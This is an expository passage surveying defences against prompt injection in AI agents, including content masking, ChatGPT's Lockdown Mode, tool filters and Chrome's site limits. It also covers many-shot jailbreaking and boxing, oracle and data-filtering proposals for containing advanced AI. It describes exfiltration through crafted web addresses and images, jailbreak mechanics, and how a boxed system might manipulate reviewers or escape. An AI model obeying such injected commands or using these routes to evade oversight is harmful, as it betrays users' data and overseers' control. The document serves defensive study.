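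Part of this disagreement is about terms. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the reader return a false answer, but they class this as an attack on the data flow. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the planner goes down the list and has the reader check whether each one is "dotfiles". If the attacker's project comes first and its name makes the reader return a false yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project, even though the attacker has added no instruction.

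UCM limits how much an attacker can convey this way. The planner may ask about each element at most five times per task, and a list of answers may contain at most ten options. If every question uses such a list, one element can convey at most

5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 17 bits

This limit makes it hard to pass on a written command, but the harm from a false answer depends on the actions that follow it, and UCM doesn't fix those in advance.

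Secure-CUA fixes the possible responses to an answer in advance, at least for the next action. Choudhary and colleagues criticise UCM because its answers return to the main planner, which can then respond in any way. In their system, a false answer can only select an option in the program that the planner has just written. If that option is harmful, Secure-CUA will still carry it out, because it guarantees how the system uses an answer, but not that the answer is true.

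The experiments of Seip and colleagues are inconclusive. The team compared UCM's labelling method with its own but never tested UCM as a complete agent. CaMeL-CUA, which doesn't check values against trusted sources, also stopped every attack in these tests, but it completed so few tasks that it may often have failed before a false value could do harm. STEER-Bench gives stronger support for the one-bit argument, because 89.5% of its attacks succeeded against a plain planner and reader.

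SA-CUA makes an exception to the one-bit argument. It uncovers short items such as prices, dates and ratings, even when an outsider controls them, on the grounds that they can't contain an instruction. But a false price can still determine which product an agent buys.

Checking values works well when a trusted source exists, such as a company address book that can expose a false email address. But if a user asks the agent to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, the only evidence may be the seller's own description, in which case the agent has to refuse, ask the user or accept the risk. For choices from a list, Nikolić and colleagues suggest the easier precaution of questioning the reader about every candidate and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

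### Deciding what to hide

Masking depends on labels that separate trusted from untrusted content. If a mislabeled review stays visible, the planner reads the instruction to use the Title field, and the rest of the design offers little protection. Nikolić and colleagues tested this by leaving one element, the text containing the attack, unmasked. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 17% for the undefended agent. They suggest that the warning in UCM's prompt made the agent cautious. If so, the remaining protection came from the model's own resistance.

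A website's owner is in the best position to provide the labels. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules for each of the three real sites they labelled by hand. A typical rule covers a whole class of elements, such as every comment. But most websites have no labels today, so a general-purpose agent would need software to produce them.

A model that reads the page to label it could itself be hijacked by a prompt injection. Nikolić and colleagues therefore remove the text and give the model only the page's structure. A title might become "text, length 79", while the name of its element still shows that it belongs to a user's post. They compared labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with human labels. Of the groups of elements that the model or the humans marked as untrusted, the model missed none on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

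Seip and colleagues obtained much worse results for the same method. On 115 captured web pages, it left 44.1% of untrusted free text visible when Qwen3.8-27B wrote the rules and 36.7% when GPT-5.6-Luna did. SA-CUA's own method left none visible with either model.

The two evaluations differ in several ways that could explain the gap. They used different models and pages, and one counted groups of elements while the other counted individual items. Seip and colleagues also define untrusted content more broadly, as anything that someone other than the site's operator can change. Their figures apply to UCM's automatic labels, not to the labels from website owners that UCM's main tests assumed.

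Even the lower error rates are a concern, because an attacker can choose where to write. If the rules mask reviews but miss sellers' names, the attacker can put an instruction in a seller's name. The average error rate over all elements therefore understates the risk when the rules consistently miss one type of element.

SA-CUA avoids such leaks by masking so broadly that it also hides much safe content. On the same web pages, it masked 76.9% of trusted items with Qwen3.8-27B and 56.3% with GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with about 5% for UCM's method. Its planner can't click on anything that remains masked, so a missing rule could make the Description field on Bob's page unusable.

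The two approaches would also fail differently when a website changes its layout. If the shop moved its reviews into a kind of element that no rule covers, UCM and Secure-CUA would show the reviews to the planner until someone updated the rules, while SA-CUA would keep them hidden. If the shop redesigned its editing form instead, SA-CUA might fail, but the other two could keep working.

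## Switching off tools and live web access

Masking depends on software that can tell a customer review from a shop's own button. A company can avoid relying on that distinction by switching off a whole capability, such as live web browsing, regardless of who wrote the content. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional security setting, works this way. OpenAI introduced it on February 13, 2026 for organisations such as companies, schools and healthcare providers, and on June 4 began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for a small group of high-risk users, such as executives and security teams, and describes it as unnecessary for most people.

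### What Lockdown Mode removes

A help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the capabilities that the setting disables or limits:

| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored ("cached") copies of pages only, so results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not display images in ordinary replies |
| Deep research, which investigates a question across many sources | Off |
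| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, a workspace inside ChatGPT | No network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse them |

Users can still upload files and pictures, generate images and share conversations, and ChatGPT's memory works as before. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user with a personal account can turn the setting off for a single chat.

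### Following an attack through Lockdown Mode

Suppose the owner of a building firm uploads a confidential bid and asks ChatGPT to compare its prices with those on a supplier's website. An attacker has hidden two commands for the model on that site, one to say that the bid is far too high and the other to send the bid's total to the attacker.

Without Lockdown Mode, the model might be able to send the total by browsing. To open a web page, software sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain other information. A request for a page called "total-482000" on the attacker's site delivers the figure even if no such page exists. Loading an image can leak data in the same way, because software has to request the image from an address. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* describes blocking image retrieval as a way to prevent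 this. ChatGPT has other protections against leaks through web addresses, so the attack might fail anyway, but Lockdown Mode doesn't rely on the model noticing the attack.

With the setting on, ChatGPT reads a stored copy of the supplier's page, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing. But if the stored copy includes the hidden commands, they still enter the context window, and ChatGPT may tell the owner that the bid is too high. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file can make an answer wrong.

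### Limits on reading and limits on sending

Lockdown Mode protects users mostly by limiting what the model can send, which keeps their data from reaching an attacker. It removes live pages mainly because opening one requires sending a request, which could carry that data. Limiting what a model reads can also protect users, by keeping an attacker's words from the model, but in Lockdown Mode the narrower perception is mostly a drawback of the defence rather than the source of its protection.

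Caching probably also makes attacks a little harder to write. The owner of a live website can show each visitor a different page, or change the text in response to what an agent has just requested. A stored copy stays the same, but an attacker can still plant an instruction before the software makes the copy.

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it uses fixed rules to block the routes by which data could leave. A sufficiently deceptive prompt might also fool a model assigned to judge each request. He also inferred from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's default configuration does not robustly protect data against a determined attacker.

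Fixed rules block only the routes for leaking data that they cover. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that the security firm Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw on September 18.

Data can also leak through connected apps. In workspaces run by an organisation, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app is less risky because it changes nothing an outsider could observe. Writing to an app is riskier, and OpenAI advises against it unless the administrator can confirm that the change is hidden from attackers. For example, adding an event to a private calendar might be acceptable, but adding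 one to a calendar customers can view could expose the user's secrets.

### Least privilege

Lockdown Mode applies the security principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who used that name in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They compared the principle to the military's "need-to-know" rule. For instance, a program that prints documents needs to read the files in the print queue but doesn't need to delete email.

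The principle is harder to apply when one model reads, decides and acts. A printing program's code determines what it does, so a developer can work out in advance what access it needs. An agent's next action depends on the text in its context window, which may include a stranger's instructions. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use any access it has at that moment, including access given for another task. For example, an assistant that is allowed to send email because its user sometimes wants a reply can also send email while it summarises spam.

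Developers therefore need to base an agent's access on its current task, not on everything it might ever do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly argues that a valid credential, such as a password or access key, may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised there.

A developer can apply least privilege by splitting the work between a planner and a reader, as CaMeL does, so that the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. When a single model does everything, the developer can only take tools or data away from it.

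### The tool filter in AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple way of switching off tools in 2024. Before their agent read any untrusted data, the model received the user's request and the full list of tools, and named the ones it would need. The agent then worked with only those tools. If the user asked for a summary of some emails, the agent might keep the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it. An injection in an email couldn't influence this choice because the model had not yet read it.

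The agent used GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The attack was a fixed message, written as if it came from the user, with an instruction to do the attacker's task first. The table compares the filter with no defence and with another simple defence, which repeats the user's request after every tool call.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
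|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

The filter greatly reduced successful attacks without measurable loss of utility. Its small gain in completed tasks may be due to chance. Repeating the request helped the agent complete more tasks, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that it would withstand an adaptive attack, since an attacker could use the injection to tell the model to ignore the instructions that follow.

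These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models resist simple injections much better and the attack was not adapted to the filter. But the main reason the filter worked doesn't depend on the model. However persuasive an injection is, an agent can't send an email without a tool for sending it. In many of the test cases, the attacker's task required changing or sending something while the user's task only required reading, so the filter could remove the tools the attacker needed without blocking the user's task.

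The filter can't help when the tools for the user's task are enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases. Paying a bill requires a tool that sends money, and an attacker who wants money sent elsewhere needs the same tool. If all the successful attacks were in this group, they succeeded in about

6.8 / 17 ≈ 40%

of it. That is closer to the 57.7% for an undefended agent than to the 6.8% average. A user who mostly asks an assistant to pay bills would therefore get much less protection than the average suggests.

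The filter also fails when nobody can know in advance which tools a task needs. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever their landlord's latest email requests, the email might call for a payment, a calendar entry or a reply. The model has to choose the tools before reading the email, so it must either keep nearly all of them or risk being unable to finish the task.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe two further weaknesses that their tests didn't cover. If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. An attacker may also only want to change the model's answer. For example, a hotel listing can contain an instruction to recommend that hotel, and this attack needs no tool beyond the one that fetched the listing.

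### The lethal trifecta

The bill-paying case shows why it isn't enough to check whether an agent needs each tool. Sometimes a task really does need a dangerous combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified the combination that makes data theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker can steal data through a prompt injection only if the model reads untrusted content containing the attacker's command, has access to private data, and can send that data over an outside connection. Removing any one of these stops the theft.

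Users can assemble this combination without realising it, because each tool may seem safe alone. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read bug reports from the public, read the user's private projects and publish proposed code changes.

He prefers removing access to relying on products that detect injections. A detector that catches 95% of attacks may sound good, but an attacker can keep trying. If each of 100 attempts independently had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

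1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it explains why Willison considers 95% a failing grade in security.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the lethal trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta advises that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

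- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

Property C covers changes, such as deleting email, as well as Willison's outside connection. In one of Willison's examples, a stranger sends a message asking an email assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to the stranger and then delete them from the inbox. Removing the assistant's ability to send anything breaks the trifecta and prevents the theft, but the assistant could still delete the emails. Under Meta's rule, an agent that also reads strangers' messages and the private inbox would need approval to delete email.

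### Testing the rules on an email assistant

Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new messages, looks things up in the existing inbox and sends replies. Because it has all three properties, an attacker could send it a spam message with instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Least privilege alone doesn't solve this, because the assistant needs all these permissions to do its job.

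Meta describes how a developer could remove each property in turn.

Without untrustworthy inputs, Email-Bot would read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The spam would never reach the model, so this is narrowing in the usual sense. But Email-Bot couldn't help with a new customer's enquiry. The trusted list can also fail, since a friend may forward a malicious message or lose control of their account.

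Without private data, a hijacked Email-Bot would have nothing valuable to reveal. Removing that data also narrows the model's perception, but it keeps out the user's secrets rather than the attacker's words. Meta's example is an assistant running in a test environment. Someone who wants help with a real inbox would have no reason to use an assistant restricted this way.

If Email-Bot could not send freely, it could write only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. It could still read and summarise everything, so this option seems to keep it most useful. Willison also considers outbound communication the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict, and he wrote in a 2025 article that vendors had usually fixed such attacks by blocking it.

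Meta warns that a user may confirm a request without looking, and that the rule doesn't prevent less serious effects, such as false statements in a summary. A spam message could still lead Email-Bot to report that a meeting has moved, and the user might miss the meeting even if the assistant sent nothing.

An agent's access can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet but not to internal systems. Software permanently switches off the agent's ability to communicate before the agent opens any internal data. The order matters because the agent may already have read an injection on the web, and the injection stays in the context window, so the agent must have no way to send out private data by the time it can see any.

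### Chrome's limits on websites

A web browser's agent can't give up reading strangers' content or acting on websites, so Google restricts where it can do each. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that gives the agent two lists of sites for each task. It may only read the sites on one list, while on the other it may also click and type. (Strictly, the lists contain "origins", the units by which browsers keep websites separate.)

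Suppose a user asks the agent to find a curry recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe site would go on the read-only list, and the supermarket would go on the list of sites where the agent can also act. If a comment below the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, the browser can block the visit because webmail isn't relevant to the task. The browser can also leave out embedded material from unlisted sites, such as an advertisement beside the recipe, so the model never receives it.

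A separate component that doesn't read untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. The agent can propose a new site but can't add one itself. Data from the permitted sites can go only to sites where the agent may act, in this case the supermarket.

These limits apply to whole sites, so they can't hide the malicious comment if the recipe site hosts it. They also can't stop the comment from making the agent order twenty bottles of an expensive sauce, because the supermarket is a permitted site.

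Chrome has a second defence for such cases, the User Alignment Critic. The main model reads the web pages and proposes an action. The critic, a separate model, approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the main model has to try something else, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user.

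This reverses the arrangement in CaMeL, because Chrome's main model reads untrusted text and can respond to whatever appears on a page. But this also lets an attacker hijack the model, so safety depends on later checks. The critic would probably flag an order for twenty bottles of sauce, but it would have more trouble with a single bottle of the wrong brand because it isn't shown the page that would reveal the mistake.

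Parker also addresses leaks through web addresses. A fixed check allows the model to open addresses it has written itself only if they are already known and public, so it can't invent one that contains a password. Some information could still escape through the choice of page. If an attacker owned 1,024 known pages on a permitted site, the agent's choice of one would reveal up to

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

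Three visits could convey 30 bits, enough to encode any nine-digit number. The critic might reject visits with no clear purpose, but Lockdown Mode blocks this channel more reliably because the attacker never learns which stored page the model opened.

Chrome relies on the user to approve the most sensitive steps. The agent needs confirmation before it visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it is designed to pause before purchases, payments and messages. The model has no direct access to the saved passwords.

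Unlike the full design, the first version had no separate read-only list and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google Cloud describes the critic and the site limits as parts of Chrome auto browse, the browser's agent feature. Parker says that Google tests these defences with automated attacks but gives no success rates, so the design can't be compared numerically with systems such as Secure-CUA.

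### Limiting the length of the input

A developer could also limit how much a model reads, whatever the source. Anthropic considered this in 2024 as a defence against many-shot jailbreaking. In this attack, a user fills a prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then ends with a real harmful question. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer it.

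Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that a few examples usually had little effect but that hundreds could overcome a model's safety training. If p is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples, their results roughly followed a power law:

−log p ≈ C × n^(−α)

The left side measures how strongly the model resists, and it shrinks as n grows. Further safety training increased C but didn't increase α, the rate at which examples weaken the resistance. Training therefore forced the attacker to use more examples but didn't remove the weakness. For instance, if α = 0.5, the attacker would need 16 times as many examples for the same effect after C quadrupled.

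Limiting input length would cap n, and Anthropic acknowledged that this was the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it preferred not to take long inputs away from everyone. In one test, checking and modifying prompts before the model received them reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Limiting length has become less practical since then. In early 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens. Windows of a million tokens are now common among leading models, and agents need much of that space for web pages, files and the results of earlier steps. Even in AgentDojo, the tool descriptions could take up 4,000 tokens, and the data for a task could add another 7,000.

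A length limit would also do little against prompt injection. The message that succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-4o in AgentDojo was a few sentences long, so any limit that allowed an ordinary email would also allow the attack.

Anthropic has since put more effort into classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that these classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Users could still submit long documents, but running the classifiers increased compute use by about 24%.

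## Keeping an advanced system ignorant of the world

Lockdown Mode, Chrome's site lists and the planner-and-reader systems all guard against an outsider who deceives or hijacks a model. Boxing instead addresses the fear that an advanced system might have harmful aims of its own. Much of the writing on boxing concerns superintelligence, which *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The main texts predate today's language models, so their arguments rest more on principle than on experiment.

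*AI Boxing (Containment)*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), lists ways to contain an AI system, including physical isolation, periodic memory resets, and limits on its outputs (what it can tell people or do to them). The page also lists limits on the system's inputs from people. These restrict what it can learn about them, on the theory that a system can't easily manipulate people it knows nothing about.

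### A simulated world

Chalmers, a philosopher, suggested that developers create the first human-level and more advanced systems inside a virtual world. The systems could act freely there without directly affecting the outside world, and people could watch how they behaved before giving them more access. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", using "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

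He argues that trying to stop information from leaving the simulation isn't enough. A simulation that nobody can observe is pointless, and observing it lets out information that affects the observers. Those observers can also give the system more access. If the system understands them, it can behave in whatever way will lead them to do so, even if it never speaks to them. A superintelligence could work out much of human psychology from human texts.

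Designers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in. They could not talk to the system or give it any material about people. They would have to rid the simulated world of quirks and any other hints that someone designed it.

In the notation of mutual information, let h stand for the facts about human beings and w for everything the system can observe in its world. Complete ignorance requires

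I(w; h) = 0

Keeping an advanced system ignorant of the world is hard because human beings write the simulation it is placed in, and their design choices can reveal facts about them. If the simulated day lasts exactly 100,000 steps, for example, the system has some evidence of a designer who counts in tens.

Chalmers accepts this and calls the leakproof world an unattainable ideal for a superintelligence. His rule about inputs seems to have softened. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), about a talk he gave that year, lists "no external input" among his conditions, while a footnote in the 2010 paper says "Minimize input".

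He still recommends the method for early systems, because it should give people at least some time to observe them without handing over control. If the systems seem benign, people can relax the restrictions in stages, starting with limited communication and later allowing physical action and access to the systems' own code. If they seem dangerous, people can keep them isolated. Switching them off might be wrong if they are conscious, but people could slow the simulation down.

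Simulating a whole physical world in detail, brains included, would take enormous computing power. Giving the world simple physics and running the minds as separate programs would take less. The inhabitants would then find no brains when they examined their own bodies, and Chalmers expects they would come to believe that the mind is separate from matter. They would also find it harder to reach and improve their own programs, which he counts as a possible advantage because it would slow any intelligence explosion.

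Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which a leakproof simulated world would have to exclude. Putting such a model in a sealed simulation afterwards would limit what it learns next, but it would already know a great deal about people.

### Systems that do not model people

A less extreme proposal lets the system learn about the real world but keeps it from modeling people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked safety researchers to put more work into advanced systems without "human models", meaning any part of a system that learns to predict or imitate human preferences, approval or thinking. A system without them might know a lot about steel and traffic flow but very little about what impresses an engineer.

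Their main argument concerns checking the system's work. Suppose a system is built to design a public transport network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and the plans look sensible. The developers have less reason to trust that impression if the system has learned what looks sensible to people.

Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose half of the plans a system produces are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good with a probability of

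(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Suppose the system has learned what reviewers look for, and its bad plans also win approval 90% of the time. The probability that an approved plan is good falls to 50%, so the review adds nothing. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. The student's score rises but becomes a less reliable measure of what they know.

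Keeping models of humans out of a system doesn't completely remove the problem. Reviewers who reject a flawed plan will adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may settle on a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure toward hidden flaws weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, not throughout its work.

Their second argument is that a programming error can do more harm when a system's objective refers to human preferences. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, the system works to frustrate those preferences, while the same mistake in a system that solves puzzles produces a bad puzzle solver. They also think that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. If a system is designed to promote human values, other parties can influence it by threatening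 those values.

Kumar and Garrabrant also describe serious difficulties with their own proposal. People find it hard to specify a complicated task fully, and a system that can't model them can't fill in what they left out. Some tasks may go better with a human-like way of thinking. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. Designing a transport network requires knowing something about how people travel.

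Human oversight also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of people. If a supervisor reads a system's reasoning and corrects it, the system learns something about the supervisor from each correction. Strict ignorance of people would therefore rule out much of the supervision that might have caught a dangerous plan, and it isn't obvious whether the ignorance or the supervision protects people better.

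Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their case as conclusive, but they think developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all. With a crude model of human approval, a system might be able to mislead its reviewers without understanding what they want.

### Oracles

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous, because its answers affect the world through the people who read them.

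*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs to reduce this danger. It assumes the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle wants to get free and at least one of its possible answers would eventually free it. An oracle without these safeguards would choose that answer.

The low-bandwidth oracle can't choose it, because the oracle may only pick from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. With 16 answers on the list, each reply carries at most 4 bits. The list might contain companies, with the question being whose shares will do best next week. If r is the chosen company's final rank and n is the number of companies, the reward is

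(n − r) / (n − 1)

With 16 companies, the best choice earns 1, the fourth best earns 12/15 = 0.8 and the worst earns 0.

The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same risk. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, this is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can't, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message.

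People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can bring about what it predicts. If investors hear that a share will rise, they may buy it and push up the price. The second design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions.

It works through occasional "erasure" events. After the oracle answers a question, a random process usually switches it off with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. Now and then, the process instead hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 when it doesn't, a suitable reward is

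R = −I × (F − o)²

Whenever people read the answer, I is 0, so the oracle gains nothing from influencing them. Its best strategy is to give the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. This holds only if the automatic scoring cannot be manipulated, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

They tested the design on a toy problem, using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 60% of the predicted figure plus 70% of what it would otherwise have been. A company on course to earn 6 earned 0.6 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8 if the network predicted 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for the predictions nobody read, but not for the ones people read.

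The remaining error is intentional. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate, but only because investors believed it.

The same property helps with warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope the prediction will help prevent them. A counterfactual oracle can warn that a dam will fail in March because it predicts what would happen if nobody received the warning. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

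The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it can only handle questions that a machine can score later. If an erasure hides its answer about whether a medical treatment works, someone still has to test the treatment, or the oracle has no incentive to answer well. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

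The proposals restrict different things:

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakproof simulation | As little as possible about people | Whatever observers can see | Left to other measures |
| No human models | Other subjects, but as little as possible about people | No special limit | A goal defined without human approval |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | No limit | One item from a fixed list | The current answer only |
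| Counterfactual oracle | No limit | Answers of any length | Accuracy when nobody reads the answer |

Neither design narrows the oracle's perception, and the low-bandwidth one even works better when the oracle knows people well. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving the oracle a list of research projects, funding both its choice and another picked at random, and rewarding it according to how much better people judge its choice to be. They don't have to define "better", because a sufficiently intelligent oracle can work out what the judges will like. Kumar and Garrabrant want to withhold this kind of knowledge.

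### How much a capable reasoner can infer

Withholding knowledge works only if the system can't reconstruct it. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a system could do this. In the story, gene selection has raised the average human IQ to 140, and the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern. The pattern is a message, and humanity works to extract everything it can from each piece.

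The story is meant to put readers in the position of the boxed system. According to a summary, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, its central claim is that a large team of physicists and cryptographers, working bit by bit, could discover something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky goes further, writing that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

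If he is right, a designer can't judge what an input reveals by asking what a person would learn from it, because people use evidence very inefficiently. By his account, even Einstein wasted most of the evidence he had. The designer also has to find every clue in advance, although the system needs to notice only some of them. The system doesn't need to be certain either, and Chalmers adds that a superintelligence might plan for the possibility that its world has designers even if it has found no sign of them.

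One reply is that intelligence can't extract information the input doesn't contain. Suppose a system has to guess a four-digit code that someone chose at random. Video of a falling apple looks the same whatever the code is, so the system's chance of guessing correctly stays at 1 in 10,000 however well it reasons. By the data-processing inequality, the same limit applies to reasoning in general, because reasoning is a way of processing the input.

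Gravity is an unusually favourable example for Yudkowsky because it follows a simple law that affects everything in the picture. Human psychology is harder to infer than gravity but easier than a random code. A system might deduce that its designers evolved, live in groups and need energy. But many different psychologies fit those facts, and the system couldn't work out from physics alone which argument would persuade a particular engineer.

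This reply holds for a system that sees only apples, but a useful system sees much more. Its task, the wording of its questions and the programming language it runs on all come from people and reflect how they think. This information also accumulates, so an input that is safe on its own may reveal a pattern when combined with earlier ones.

Another reply is that no real machine is an ideal reasoner. The number of possible explanations for a few frames of video is enormous, and searching through them takes time and computing power. The story shows how far people fall short of the ideal, but not how much of that gap a given machine will close. Chalmers' more modest hope, a period of safe observation for early systems, is therefore less vulnerable to the objection than the leakproof ideal is. But a better reasoner learns more from the same input, so the same filter would leave improved systems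 less ignorant, and designers would have to reassess it for each new system.

Current models offer only indirect evidence, because none of the leading ones was kept ignorant of the world. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases in one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2, which was trained on a vast body of human writing, considered the possibility that it was being tested.

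### Whether an ignorant system is useful

Even if designers found a way to keep a system ignorant, they would still have to find a use for it. Removing facts about people also removes much of what makes an answer helpful to them. For example, a system can't design a medicine without information about human bodies, or choose good locations for bus stops without information about people's habits.

Mathematics is the most promising exception. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses single-domain oracles, using mathematical computation as its example. A system can prove a theorem without knowing who wants the proof, and a separate program can check every step of a formal proof. This avoids the problem with the transport plans because the check doesn't depend on a reviewer's impression. But the paper warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in such an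 oracle to manipulate the user.

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) can get by without human models. But they doubt that this is enough, because someone still has to use the theorems or machines to create a better future, and a powerful tool that takes no account of human values doesn't do that for them. Such a tool may also help whoever controls it to do harm. For example, a boxed prover that knows nothing about the world could still give a criminal a way to break encryption.

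Adding information about people makes the system more useful but also gives it more to infer from, so the usefulness objection and Yudkowsky's argument pull the designer in opposite directions. Whether a workable compromise exists depends on the task. There seems to be a fair amount of room for one when the system checks a computer chip's design, and very little when it advises a government.

### Removing knowledge from training data

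Developers can test a weaker kind of ignorance on ordinary language models by removing one dangerous subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological threats. They focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but somebody else can train the refusals away. Earlier safeguards of this kind had rarely lasted more than a few dozen parameter updates during hostile retraining.

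The team built a multi-stage filter to remove text about the subject, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Here the filter T acts on the training data rather than the input x, so it changes what the model f learns before anyone uses it.

The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They did more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

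But the filtered models could still read and reason about the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. For an attacker who already has the right documents, pasting them into the prompt is far easier than retraining the model. The protection is therefore greatest when the attacker doesn't have the documents and the model can't search for them. A company that runs its own model could also block searches on the subject, but nobody can do that for a model that strangers run on their own computers.

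The experiment gives some support to the idea that ignorance can be a safeguard, at least for detailed facts that a model can't easily work out. Laboratory knowledge is closer to the random code than to gravity, since much of it comes from trial and error. But the models were small by current standards, and the tests don't show whether a much more capable model could rebuild the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

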